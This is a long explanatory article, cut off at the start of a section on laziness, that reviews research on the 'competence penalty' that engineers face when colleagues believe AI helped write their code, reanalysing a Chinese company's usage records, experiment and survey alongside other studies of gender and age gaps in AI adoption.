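# The competence penalty for engineers who use AI tools: evidence, causes and consequences

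## How engineers are judged, and what the company study set out to explain

In research on AI at work, a competence penalty is the drop in how competent people judge a worker to be when they believe AI helped with the work, even though the work is the same. Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu proposed the idea in a 2025 working paper on the software engineers of one large technology company. The company had installed an AI coding tool on every engineer's machine and promoted it for a year, but by the end of that year most of the engineers had never used it. Gai, Hou and Tu argued that the engineers had a social reason to avoid the tool, because colleagues and managers might think less of them for using it. Other researchers have since looked for the penalty in other workplaces, and an experiment at Microsoft did not find it.

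Why an engineer might worry about this at all becomes clearer once one knows how much of the job happens in front of colleagues.

### Code review

An engineer who has fixed a bug or built a feature normally submits a pull request before the new code goes into the company's product. A pull request is a proposal that shows which lines of the program would change, usually with a short message on what the change is for. Colleagues then read it, which is called code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which the engineer who submitted the change (the author) or a piece of software picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers comment on particular lines, the author answers and revises, and the reviewers then accept the change, reject it or wait for another round.

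Code review catches mistakes, but it also helps engineers learn from each other's code and keep track of what the rest of the team is doing. It replaced code inspection, an older and heavier practice in which people with assigned roles held formal meetings. Modern review is lighter but continual. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' summer 2026 survey of developers at a large multinational software company spent six to ten hours a week on it.

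Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* that reviewers typically see the author's name, photo and job title alongside the code, and increasingly a note on whether the author used AI. People take in more of this information than they realise. In an eye-tracking study cited in the paper, every programmer looked at the authors' profile pictures while reading pull requests, but only 2% reported having done so.

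### From a review to a rating, a promotion and pay

Engineers form opinions of each other largely through code. In a doctoral dissertation on code review, Bosu surveyed open-source developers (people who write software that anyone may use and modify) and found that coding-related factors shaped their impressions of their peers more than anything else did. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) summarises later work by Bosu and others, which found that the quality of the code under review affected how reliable, expert and trustworthy its author seemed, and that those impressions carried over into future collaborations. Open-source developers with a strong reputation also got feedback faster and were more likely to have their changes accepted.

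Inside a company, these opinions can affect a person's pay through formal appraisal. Engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) said their evaluations drew on, among other things, the number of defects reported against their code and feedback from peers. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), a committee at Google at that time decided promotions based on the candidate's self-review, peer reviews and the manager's appraisal. Annual bonuses and share grants also depended on performance. *Wisdom of collaborators* (2019), which proposes appraisal by close colleagues, lists reputation alongside performance as a major influence on wages, promotion and firing. It also reports that up to 90% of managers feel they lack accurate information about how their staff perform. Such managers have good reason to listen to what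 the team thinks of someone.

Opinions of a coder also depend on more than the code. In *Decoding Gender Bias*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024) examined 60,000 mock video interviews on a practice platform for software engineers. Women received slightly lower average ratings than men for code quality and problem solving, and automated measures of coding performance accounted for only half of the gap.

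Still, a single code review might not affect an engineer's pay, because the peer reviews that Google's committees read sum up months of working together. Gai has said that the competence penalty could spill over into promotions and salaries, but that is a projection. The company study measured use of the tool, ratings of a stranger's competence, and engineers' own expectations.

### AI coding assistants in 2024 and in 2026

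An AI coding assistant writes or completes program code on request or as the engineer types. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), the fullest press summary of the working paper, describes the assistant in the company study as much like GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. It could finish a line the engineer had begun or generate new code, and engineers could switch it on with one click. The company's internal tests had shown productivity gains of up to 30%.

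Other large firms, including IBM, were introducing similar tools. In *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, Weisz, Kumar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 669 users of IBM's assistant, which was built for tasks such as writing, documenting and testing code. They concluded that it often increased productivity on balance, though not for everyone, and that it raised new questions about who owns generated code and who is responsible for it. With tools of this kind, the engineer was still clearly the author, because the assistant offered a few lines and the engineer accepted, changed or rejected them.

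By late 2026, many of the tools work as agents, programs that take a task and carry out the steps on their own, up to producing a whole pull request. Newman and colleagues describe AI that writes code faster than people can review it, and code authors who often use an agent to handle reviewers' comments. A few companies, including OpenAI and StrongDM, have built automated "factories" that develop software with little or no human involvement, and StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review. Among developers who answered a question about how their own reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards design and intent, while 14% disagreed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed engineers over time, found a similar shift among those writing code, who often produced output faster and put more of their effort into supervising, correcting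 and checking the AI's work.

"This engineer used AI" meant something different in 2024 than it did by late 2025. At the company in the study, it set an engineer apart from the majority and referred to fairly modest help. At Microsoft in the autumn of 2025, 97.8% of the 447 engineers in the experiment by Butler and colleagues said they used AI to generate code at least occasionally. Someone told that one of these engineers used AI would learn almost nothing about that person, and wouldn't know whether the AI had finished a line or written all the code.

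### The company study

Gai and Hou work at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management, and Tu works at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's Faculty of Business, according to *‘Competence penalty’*, an article in the trade magazine HR Reporter. Their working paper, *Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology*, appeared in 2025 on SSRN, an online archive where social scientists post papers before journal publication. Butler and colleagues still cited that version in 2026.

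Harvard Business Review then published a shorter account for managers, *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, on 1 August 2025. It has a fourth author, Oguz Acar, listed by King's College London as a professor of marketing and innovation (*Professor Oguz A. Acar*). The University of Hong Kong's Centre for AI, Management and Organization also carries the article in its working-paper series, as Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025). All of these report the same data, so none replicates another. They sometimes divide the data differently. Çıtak's summary sets the threshold for "mature-age" engineers at 32, while the magazine article reports on engineers aged 40 and older.

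Butler and colleagues don't name the company, but they describe it as a large Chinese technology company. A reader of the magazine article might not guess this, because its opening moves from the company's disappointed vice-president of engineering to "corporate America". A column in Forbes, *Women Who Use AI At Work Face A Predictable ‘Competence Penalty’*, adds that the company ranks in the top 50 of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, and that its leaders approached the researchers to understand the poor uptake. That column is the only source for both details. If the leaders did approach the researchers, that helps to explain how outside academics got a year of internal usage data.

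The study has three parts:

- The usage records show which of 28,698 full-time engineers used the assistant between January and December 2024, and how heavily.
- In the experiment, 1,026 of the company's engineers rated the same piece of code and its supposed author, while the researchers varied whether that author was a man or a woman and whether AI had helped.
- In the survey, 919 engineers said how far they expected their manager to think less of their coding ability for using AI, and the researchers compared the answers with whether each engineer had adopted the tool.

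### The argument in five premises

The study rests on the idea that code written with help is weaker evidence of an engineer's ability than code the engineer wrote alone. In the words of the working paper, the use of technology "signals a lack of competence to perform the task independently". Gai, Hou and Tu expected the effect to be strongest for people whose competence others already doubt. Their two examples, which Hujber quotes in *Employee use and perceived impacts on their competence*, are women in male-dominated fields and older engineers in fast-moving technology firms.

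Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Uptake of the assistant was low and unequal, although all engineers had equal access to it.
2. Reviewers rate an author as less competent when they believe that AI helped to write the code.
3. Reviewers mark women down more than men for it.
4. Engineers expect this to happen to them (the anticipated penalty).
5. That expectation keeps them from using the tool.

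The usage records bear on premise 1, the experiment on premises 2 and 3, and the survey on premises 4 and 5. The conclusion that fear of a penalty holds back adoption requires only premises 4 and 5. Engineers could avoid the tool even if their fear were mistaken, and the company could then fix the problem by telling them so. The experiment adds evidence that the fear is justified, in which case reassurance would mislead engineers and the reviewers would have to change.

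The last premise is also the hardest to establish because it is causal, and a survey can only show that engineers who expect a penalty tend to use the tool less. Never having tried the assistant might instead lead people to think worse of it and its users.

### Four statistical terms

Researchers *pre-register* a study when they file their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This stops them from choosing afterwards whichever result looks best. Suppose a team compares two groups on 20 unrelated measures, the groups do not differ on any of them, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a team with no plan on file could report only the false alarms and leave out the other results. Harvard Business Review describes the company experiment as pre-registered. Çıtak uses the word for the experiment but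 not for the usage records or the survey, and Butler and colleagues say they did not pre-register their experiment at Microsoft.

*Cohen's d* expresses the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If one group of authors gets an average rating of 7.0 and another 6.4, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.6 divided by 2, or 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At a d of 0.3, the two groups overlap a great deal. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random author from the higher group outscores a random author from the lower group about 58% of the time. The company study's headline 9% drop in rated competence corresponds to a d of 0.31.

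An *odds ratio* compares the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an engineer has adopted a tool, between two groups. The odds are the share who have adopted divided by the share who have not, so 60% adoption means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the company survey, each extra point of anticipated penalty on a seven-point scale was associated with an odds ratio of 0.76. Starting from odds of 1.5, one more point gives 1.5 × 0.76 = 1.14, or adoption of about 53%. The share of adopters in this example therefore falls by about a ninth, not by 24%.

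An *interaction* is present when the size of one effect depends on another factor, here when the AI penalty differs between men and women. Suppose a note about AI lowers men's average rating from 7.0 to 6.6 and women's from 6.5 to 5.7. The interaction is the difference between the two drops, 0.8 minus 0.4, or 0.4. If both ratings had fallen by 0.6, the interaction would be zero, even though women would still score lower than men with or without the note. With four groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference between the drops is twice as wide as the margin on the average drop. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that reviewers penalise AI use but too small to show that they penalise women more.

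## Who used the AI assistant when everyone had access

The company installed the assistant for every engineer and built it into their normal coding software. Gai told HR Reporter that a dedicated team promoted it. After twelve months, in December 2024, 41% of the engineers (11,897 of 28,698) had used it.

An engineer counted as an adopter after using the tool once, even if they never used it again. The other 59% of engineers had never tried it. Other employers have also had trouble getting staff to use AI tools. Hujber cites a New York Times report that about 200,000 JPMorgan employees had access to an AI assistant and only about half used it.

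### Men and women over the year

According to Çıtak, 9% of the men and 5% of the women tried the tool in the first month, and by month twelve 43% of the men and 31% of the women had tried it. The gap tripled from 4 to 12 percentage points, although men went from being 1.8 times as likely as women to have tried the tool to 1.4 times as likely. Later adoption among engineers who had not tried it in the first month is a better measure of whether women were catching up. About 37% of those men tried it over the next eleven months, compared with 27% of those women, so women were still adopting more slowly well after the launch.

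The gender gap explains very little of the low uptake, though. The percentages imply that women made up only about one engineer in eight, so the overall rate of 41% is close to the men's rate. If women had adopted the tool at the men's rate, overall uptake would have been 43%. More than four-fifths of the engineers who never used the tool were men. An explanation that applies mainly to women might account for the gap, but not for most of the low uptake that disappointed the company.

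### Two figures that need correcting

Çıtak gives an odds ratio of 1.29 for the gender gap in month twelve, but the adoption percentages imply 1.68. The men's odds of having adopted were 43/57, or 0.754, and the women's were 31/69, or 0.449. Rounding in the percentages could lower the 1.68 only to about 1.6.

The smaller figure probably comes from a conversion. The summary reports a chi-square statistic of 172.50, which measures how far the counts depart from what they would be if men and women adopted at the same rate. One can turn this into φ, the correlation between gender and adoption, then into Cohen's d, and then into an odds ratio:

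- φ = √(172.50 / 28,698) = 0.078
- d = 2φ / √(1 − φ²) = 0.156
- odds ratio = e^(1.65d) = 1.29

The same steps reproduce the other two odds ratios in the summary, 1.07 for gender in month one and 1.23 for age in month twelve. But the second step assumes two groups of equal size. Women were about an eighth of the workforce, so the conversion understates the gap, and 1.7 is the better figure. The month-one gap of 9% to 5% in a workforce this large should produce a much bigger chi-square than the reported 11.34, so either one of those numbers is wrong or the test covered fewer engineers.

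The sources also differ on the age threshold, which is 32 in Çıtak's summary and 40 in the Harvard Business Review article. TBS Graduates' *The hidden cost of using AI at work*, which summarises that article, reports 39% adoption in the older group. The two accounts probably describe the same engineers, and 32 fits the figures better. Hujber puts the age gap in month twelve at 5 points, so if 39% of the older engineers had adopted, about 44% of the younger ones had. For the overall rate to be 41%, the older group must have been roughly half the workforce. The median age was 31 among the engineers in the experiment and 30 among those in the survey. Neither group was a random sample of the company, since about half of each were women, but a workforce close to that young would not have half its engineers over 40.

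### How much the adopters used it

Among the adopters, men used the assistant more than women and younger engineers used it more than older ones. Çıtak reports these medians:

| Median per adopter | Men | Women | r | Under 32 | 32 and over | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 327 | 222 | 0.03 | 424 | 240 | 0.09 |
| Lines of AI-generated code copied | 34 | 15 | 0.07 | 41 | 24 | 0.08 |

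The r columns give an effect size for which 0 means no difference and 0.1 is conventionally small. All four values are below 0.1, but they are statistically significant because a sample of nearly 12,000 people is large enough to detect tiny differences. The groups overlap almost completely despite the gaps between their medians, because use varied so much from one engineer to the next. If r comes from the rank test normally used for such skewed data, a randomly chosen male adopter sent more prompts than a randomly chosen female adopter about 53% of the time and copied more lines about 57% of the time.

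The numbers in the table are surprisingly small. The typical male adopter copied 34 lines of AI-generated code in up to a year, which an engineer could write by hand in a morning. The count may leave out completions that engineers accepted as they typed, and some engineers may have used the tool to ask questions. Unless the count missed much of their use, most adopters barely used the assistant to write code, and the 41% figure overstates how established it was in their work.

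According to TBS Graduates, the company estimated that low uptake cost it up to 14% of annual profits, or hundreds of millions. Any such estimate depends on how much the non-users would have gained from the tool. The 30% productivity gain in the company's internal tests was the top of the range, and the non-users would have saved very little time if they had used the tool as the typical adopter did.

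### Reasons other than reputation

Gai, Hou and Tu wrote that the differences in adoption "cannot be explained by variations in access, skills, policy, or job function". Everyone had the tool, which rules out unequal access, and the company promoted it to all engineers, which makes unequal policy unlikely. Skills and job function are harder to rule out. Some software engineers build web pages and others maintain twenty-year-old billing systems, and an assistant may help one group much more than the other. A chi-square test compares all the men with all the women, without adjusting for team, programming language or rank. If older engineers spent more of the day designing systems and reviewing other people's code, for example, they would have had less use for a tool that completes lines of code, whether or not they worried about their reputation.

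The assistant may also not have been good enough in 2024. Slashdot's *AI Slows Down Some Experienced Software Developers, Study Finds* quotes a Reuters report on a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had seasoned open-source developers use the coding assistant Cursor on projects they already knew well, and found that AI slowed them down. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, said in LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) that models weren't yet great with large codebases or where precision mattered. The tools have improved a lot since these 2025 judgements, but the company's engineers were deciding whether to use the assistant in 2024.

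A mediocre tool would explain why so many men ignored it and why adopters copied so little. It is a weaker explanation for why some engineers never tried it, unless colleagues had told them not to bother. It also doesn't explain the gender gap unless women found the tool less useful than men did. Gai told HR Reporter that the company's female engineers had no objection to the tool and felt it made them more productive, yet still did not use it. Someone who has never used a tool can't know what it does for her own work, so these women may have been occasional users, or they may have been repeating what the company had told them. In *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026), women rated a comparable assistant less useful than men did, with an average of 3.23 against 3.76, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

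The effort of learning to use the assistant is another possible reason for the gaps in adoption. Turning it on took one click, but getting good results takes practice. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of people who build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, quotes a developer with fourteen years' experience who called his own AI literacy thin. Another, with more than twenty years, found an early session with an AI agent "humbling". The study concludes that working well with AI is a separate skill, which some senior engineers lack and some juniors already have. Such agents are much more demanding to use than the company's assistant was in 2024, so the assistant was probably easier to learn. Usage records alone could not show how much the effort of learning mattered, but Gai, Hou and Tu also asked about it in their survey. They concluded, as Hujber quotes them,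 that the anticipated penalty "explained adoption gaps better" than factors such as perceived learning cost.

Confidence could matter too. *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2025) cites earlier research in which women tended to be less confident in their ability with technology and more averse to risk when using it. Engineers with these traits might avoid an unfamiliar tool even if nobody would know they had used it.

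### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, who works on AI at the University of Montreal, told LeadDev that the researchers "seem to assume adoption is good" and do not consider that engineers might have legitimate reservations. He said the tool might not be that good, and that engineers might fear rare but very damaging mistakes or expect their skills to atrophy. They might also think that automation threatens their livelihood or will end in a loss of meaningful human oversight.

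Krueger suggested these as possible reasons, without evidence that engineers at this company held them. At least one has experimental support. PPC Land describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers learned a new Python library with or without AI help. Those with AI finished only marginally faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. An engineer who cared more about understanding the code than about saving a few minutes would have had a decent reason not to use the assistant.

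Reservations like these could also produce a gender gap if women hold them more often. Lean In's *Women use AI less often at work and get less credit*, a survey of 1,015 American adults in March 2026, found that 22% of women and 16% of men had ethical reservations about AI, and 22% of women and 17% of men questioned its accuracy. Mara Bolis, a workplace AI adoption strategist, told Fortune (2026) that women's hesitancy shows "discernment", not a lack of competence. But the differences are modest. Even if every American with ethical reservations refused to use AI, the resulting gap would be 6 points, half the gap at the company.

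Women may also get less encouragement. In Lean In's survey, 37% of men and 30% of women said their manager had encouraged them to use AI. The company promoted its assistant to everybody, but its managers may not have recommended it equally to everyone on their teams.

In the usage logs, a woman who feared her manager's opinion, a man who found the suggestions useless and a colleague who wanted to keep their skills sharp would all appear as engineers with no recorded use. The logs therefore establish the first premise, that uptake was low and unequal despite equal access, but are almost no help in explaining why.

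### Gaps in other places

Similar gaps in places where colleagues don't review each other's code would weaken the case for a cause specific to the company. For *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) surveyed 595 students at a Norwegian business school between November 2023 and April 2024. Of the men, 75.7% used ChatGPT or similar tools at least occasionally, compared with 60.7% of the women, not counting those who had tried them only a few times. Men were also more than twice as likely to pay for a subscription. The students followed the same programme and took mostly compulsory courses, so differences in their work are unlikely to explain the gap.

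Attitudes differed, however. When the first answer was poor, 71% of the men kept trying, against 55% of the women. Men were also more likely to reject the idea that using AI for course assignments was cheating (64% against 50%). The gender gap was no longer significant once Carvajal and colleagues controlled for a full set of such preferences, perceptions and exposure to the technology. This is limited evidence that these factors caused the gap, because one of the best predictors of use was how much a student enjoyed the tools, and people may come to enjoy a tool because they use it.

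In an experiment within the same survey, 87.3% of the men and 82.8% of the women intended to use AI when they imagined a course that allowed it. When the course banned it, the figures fell to 66.7% and 45.6%. The gap among the students was therefore 4.5 points with permission and 21.1 points without it. At the company, a gap of 12 points opened even though management actively promoted the tool. Students' answers about an imaginary course may be a poor guide to what people do. Or official approval may count for less at work, where colleagues may still disapprove. This second explanation is closer to what Gai, Hou and Tu argue.

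Since 2024, women have largely caught up in trying chatbots. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans who had used one rose from 39% to 50% among men and from 28% to 47% among women, though the wording of the question changed slightly. OpenAI, which estimates gender from users' first names, put women at 37% of ChatGPT's users in January 2024, when its records begin, and 52% by July 2025. They were still over half in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Those counts include only consumer accounts and exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they are weak evidence about programmers at work.

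Men still use AI more often. In Pew Research Center's survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used chatbots daily, and 40% of employed men and 35% of employed women used them for work. In Lean In's survey, 78% of men and 73% of women had used AI at work, and 33% of men and 27% of women did so daily. With only about a thousand respondents, though, a 5-point difference between men and women could be due to chance.

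In browsing data recorded for the Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), men and women did not differ significantly in whether they had ever used AI, but men who used it spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools, against 2.9% for women. In the company's records, by contrast, there was a large gap in whether men and women tried the assistant and only a slight one in how much adopters used it. This suggests that whatever held women back at the company did so before they first tried the assistant. Fear of being judged would fit this pattern, but so would any other reason for not starting.

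Evidence on people who write code for research is mixed. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that among 744 scientists who program, women used AI coding tools slightly less often than men, and gender explained less than 1% of the variation. The gap is much wider for coding agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Men did so at more than twice the rate of women. The difference held within disciplines and career stages, and it was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI. Anthropic recruited the respondents for a study that offered access to its own product, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.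 Still, the gender gap in coding agents was wide in the same month that Pew found almost no gap in having ever used a chatbot. Each new kind of tool may start with its own gender gap. If so, the company's records from 2024 captured an early stage, when use was far below the near-universal level that Butler and colleagues found at Microsoft.

The company's age gap was 5 points, and gaps elsewhere tend to be larger. Built In's *AI Is Creating a Generational Divide at Work* cites a 2025 London School of Economics survey in which 83% of Generation Z workers used AI at work, compared with 73% of millennials, 60% of Generation X and 52% of baby boomers. Among Anthropic's social scientists, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used coding agents weekly, and tenured professors did so at less than half that rate. Stanford Social Innovation Review cites a Deloitte study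 that found the gender gap widest among people aged 45 and over. The company's figures could not show such a pattern, because they split engineers at age 32, which puts a 33-year-old and a 55-year-old in the same group.

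## The experiment: identical code, lower ratings of its author

To test whether AI use by itself lowers colleagues' respect for an engineer, Gai, Hou and Tu had to keep the code the same and change only what reviewers believed about how it was written. The company's usage records could not settle the question, because the engineers who adopted the assistant wrote different code from the others and may have differed in skill. If their code was worse, colleagues had a good reason to think less of them.

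The competence penalty can then be written as a formula:

*competence penalty = average competence rating without AI − average competence rating with AI, for the same work*

The penalty is in reviewers' opinions, so engineers who use AI could be better than their colleagues on average and still be penalized. Gai, Hou and Tu expected to find the penalty in "high-stakes environments" (quoted in HR Reporter), meaning places where status, credibility and promotion depend on looking competent.

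### What each engineer saw

The participants were 1,026 engineers at the company, 513 of them women. Each read a short piece of Python code that a fellow engineer had supposedly written. The researchers described this author as either a man or a woman, working either with or without AI. The code was identical in all four versions, each of which went to about 256 participants if the groups were equal in size. Participants then rated the author's competence and the quality of the code, and estimated how much the author had contributed.

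According to Çıtak, the researchers called the author's gender "competence scrutiny" and treated women as the high-scrutiny group.

Part of the design can be inferred from the reported statistics. The main test has 1,022 degrees of freedom, which is the number of participants minus the number of group averages the test estimates. This matches 1,026 people in four groups, each judging a single author. So each engineer saw only one version, and the analysis included all 1,026. The researchers could still have removed people before reaching that number, such as those who failed an attention check.

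Showing each person only one version adds noise, because some reviewers are harsher than others and each gives a single rating. But a participant who sees only one author has nothing to compare, and is less likely to guess what the researchers are varying and answer accordingly. In a study at Microsoft, Butler and colleagues instead had every participant review code from four authors, two of whom had supposedly used AI. This removes most of the noise from differences in harshness, but makes the purpose of the study easier to guess.

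The wording of the AI disclosure also matters. At Microsoft, it was either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". Acar and colleagues describe the conditions in the company experiment only as "with or without AI assistance", which could mean anything from one completed line to the whole snippet. Participants seem to have imagined something close to the whole snippet, because they credited the AI-assisted author with only 35 to 40% of the work. Most adopters at the company used the assistant far more lightly, so the experiment probably measured the penalty for heavier AI use than was normal there.

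### A drop of 0.62 points

On an 11-point scale, reviewers rated the author's competence at an average of 6.80 when they believed the author had worked without AI and 6.18 when they believed AI had helped. The 0.62-point drop is 9.1% of 6.80, which Acar and colleagues report as "9% lower".

A percentage drop in a rating is a bit arbitrary because it depends on where the scale starts. An 11-point scale can run from 0 to 10 or from 1 to 11. Adding one to every rating would have made the drop 8% (from 7.80 to 7.18), and subtracting one would have made it 11%. Cohen's d doesn't have this problem, because shifting the scale changes neither the gap between the groups nor the spread of the ratings. Here, Cohen's d was 0.31, so the standard deviation was about 2 points.

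If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a random reviewer who believed the author had worked alone gave a higher rating than a random reviewer who believed AI had helped. With no penalty, the chance would be 50%. On the same assumption, about 38% of reviewers who believed AI had helped rated the author above the unassisted author's average, compared with half of those who believed the author had worked alone.

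A penalty of this size would matter more if a company used the ratings to pick out a few top engineers. If it shortlisted people on a single rating, with the cutoff set so that 10% of unassisted authors passed, only about 5.6% of equally good AI-assisted authors would pass.

Everyone in the experiment judged the same code, so the spread of 2 points within each group comes from disagreement among reviewers, not from differences between authors. More than one person usually forms an opinion of an engineer, and averaging their ratings would cancel out much of this disagreement. If nine reviewers who knew whether each author had used AI rated the authors independently, and a manager averaged their ratings, the spread would shrink from 2 points to about 0.67. The unassisted author would then get the higher average 74% of the time. But that calculation assumes that both engineers write equally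 good code. Real engineers differ in ability, sometimes by a lot, and those differences could easily outweigh a gap of 0.62 points.

The 9% figure also comes from an experiment in which about half of the participants judged a woman, whereas women make up about an eighth of the company's workforce. Reviewers marked women down by 0.83 points for using AI and men by 0.41. Weighted to match the workforce, the average penalty would be nearer 0.46 points, or 7%.

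### The rating of the code hardly changed

Participants also rated the quality of the code, and the statement about AI made little difference to those ratings. The two averages were 7.02 and 6.90. Çıtak does not indicate which belongs to the AI-assisted code, but any penalty was at most 0.12 points. If the statement had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 27% of the time (p = .265).

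Reviewers rated the engineer 9% worse when they thought AI had helped to write the code, but they rated the code itself about the same. The press has sometimes confused the two results. LeadDev, for example, reported that reviewers rated the code 9% worse.

The table compares the two results. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published averages and test results, and the code quality row assumes the lower average belongs to the AI-assisted code.

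| What reviewers rated | Drop with AI | 95% range | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the author | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Quality of the code | 0.12 | −0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 |

The effect on the code's rating was not significant, but reviewers might still have marked the code down by as much as a third of a point. Two effects don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other is not. If both ratings used the same scale, though, the author's rating fell by 0.50 points more than the code's, which exceeds the margin of error of about 0.32. That margin treats the two ratings as unrelated. Reviewers who liked the code probably also liked its author, which would make the true margin smaller and the evidence for a difference stronger.

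A label can change how professional engineers rate code, even when they can read the code themselves. At Microsoft, Butler and colleagues found that reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author was labeled a junior engineer instead of a very senior one. Labels about AI can also affect ratings of writing. Cheong (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, found that disclosed AI use lowered ratings of the text itself.

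Reviewers thought the code was about as good when they believed the engineer had used AI, but they still thought less of the engineer. The penalty therefore didn't come from a belief that AI made the code worse, and the company couldn't answer these reviewers with evidence that the assistant produced good code. They may have been prejudiced against people who use AI, or they may have reasoned that good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's ability when the engineer had help. The two average ratings fit either explanation.

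### Why the label must have caused the drop

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the four groups should have differed only by chance in skill, seniority and attitudes to AI. Chance is a poor explanation for the result, because if the statement about AI made no difference, a gap of 0.62 points or more would occur roughly once in two million such experiments. Since the code was the same, the statement is the only remaining explanation for the gap.

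The experiment was pre-registered, which matters less for a result this strong than for weaker ones, such as comparisons between smaller groups of reviewers.

The experiment compared "with AI" to "without AI" and had no condition in which reviewers knew nothing about the author's AI use, so random assignment can't show which of the two statements moved the ratings. In ordinary code review in 2024, reviewers often didn't know whether the author had used AI, because a finished line of code doesn't reveal whether a tool completed it. If participants read an explicit statement that the author had not used AI, some may have been impressed and raised their ratings. Part of the 0.62-point difference would then be a bonus for working alone instead of a penalty for using AI. A third group with no statement about AI would have separated the two effects. This matters for an engineer deciding whether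 to mention AI use, because the alternative is usually to say nothing, not to say that no AI was involved.

Participants who skimmed past the statement about AI would have biased the result in the other direction. If a fifth of the participants in the company experiment missed it, the drop among those who noticed it would have been about 0.78 points, not 0.62. It is hard to tell how many people noticed a label by asking them about it afterwards. When Butler and colleagues asked participants at Microsoft for the author's job level after each review, only 48.1% of the answers matched the level on the screen, apparently because many people took the question as a request to guess the level from the code.

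Participants may also have said what they thought the company wanted to hear. Any such effect probably made the penalty look smaller, because the company had spent a year promoting the assistant and engineers who wanted to please management would have favored authors who used it.

### From one snippet to everyday code review

The experiment had 1,026 reviewers but only one piece of code. That is enough to estimate the penalty for this snippet quite precisely, but it is little help in estimating how much the penalty varies from one piece of code to another. Reviewers may think an engineer who needs help with a simple function must be weak, yet see nothing wrong with using AI for a large, tedious change. They may also be more forgiving of AI use when the code is excellent, or less forgiving when it has a bug the author should have caught. Butler and colleagues had fewer than half as many reviewers,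 but their result has a broader base because they used four snippets in two programming languages, three with deliberate bugs and one without.

Participants also knew almost nothing about the author beyond gender and AI use. Butler and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with little direct knowledge of a colleague judged that colleague's expertise by cues such as job tenure. In a real team, someone who has read fifty of an engineer's pull requests has much better evidence of her ability than a note about AI on the next one. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how engineers judge a new hire or someone from another department than to how they judge a close colleague. However, a team that labels AI use on every pull request would show reviewers the cue repeatedly, and no participant saw it more than once.

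The author was also fictional, so no one's promotion depended on the ratings. Gai, Hou and Tu expected the penalty where a lot is at stake, so this result doesn't fit the theory well. The participants did work in such a place, though, and may have rated the code out of habits formed there. Real stakes could make reviewers more careful, or harsher towards someone competing for the same promotion. Butler and colleagues say that experiments like theirs, which leave out interaction between colleagues, could overstate or understate the effects of an author's status in real reviews.

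The size of the penalty is also specific to one company at one time. Reviewers who had never used the assistant accounted for nearly all of it, so the average depends heavily on how many such reviewers a company has. A study of one company's engineers can't show whether the penalty exists in other occupations. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre told HR Reporter that the problem was very unlikely to be unique to engineering and coding, and she may be right. Butler and colleagues detected no penalty even among other engineers, at a company where nearly everyone used AI.

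Finally, the participants acted as peers, while the engineers in the company survey said what they expected their managers to think. Managers might judge AI use more kindly, since they answer for what the team delivers and may care less about who wrote the code. Or they might judge it more harshly, because they read less of the code and have less evidence to judge by. Peers' opinions can still reach managers through peer reviews, but arguing from the experiment that the engineers' fears were justified also requires assuming that managers react to AI use much as the peers did.

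## Other penalties for using AI at work: laziness, lower pay and less help

Reviewers in the company experiment thought less of an engineer's ability when they believed AI had helped. People who use AI at work can also seem lazy, earn less for the same work and get less help from colleagues. Researchers have tested each of these penalties, mostly outside software engineering.

These penalties are worth distinguishing because one can occur without the others. A reviewer may think an engineer is brilliant but lazy. A client may think highly of a freelancer and still pay less for a job that AI shortened from two days to two hours. The remedies differ too. An engineer could answer doubts about her competence by solving a problem without AI in front of her colleagues, but that wouldn't show that she had worked hard on last week's pull request. Ratings of competence and laziness are also only opinions,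 whereas pay and help show whether people act on them.

### Laziness

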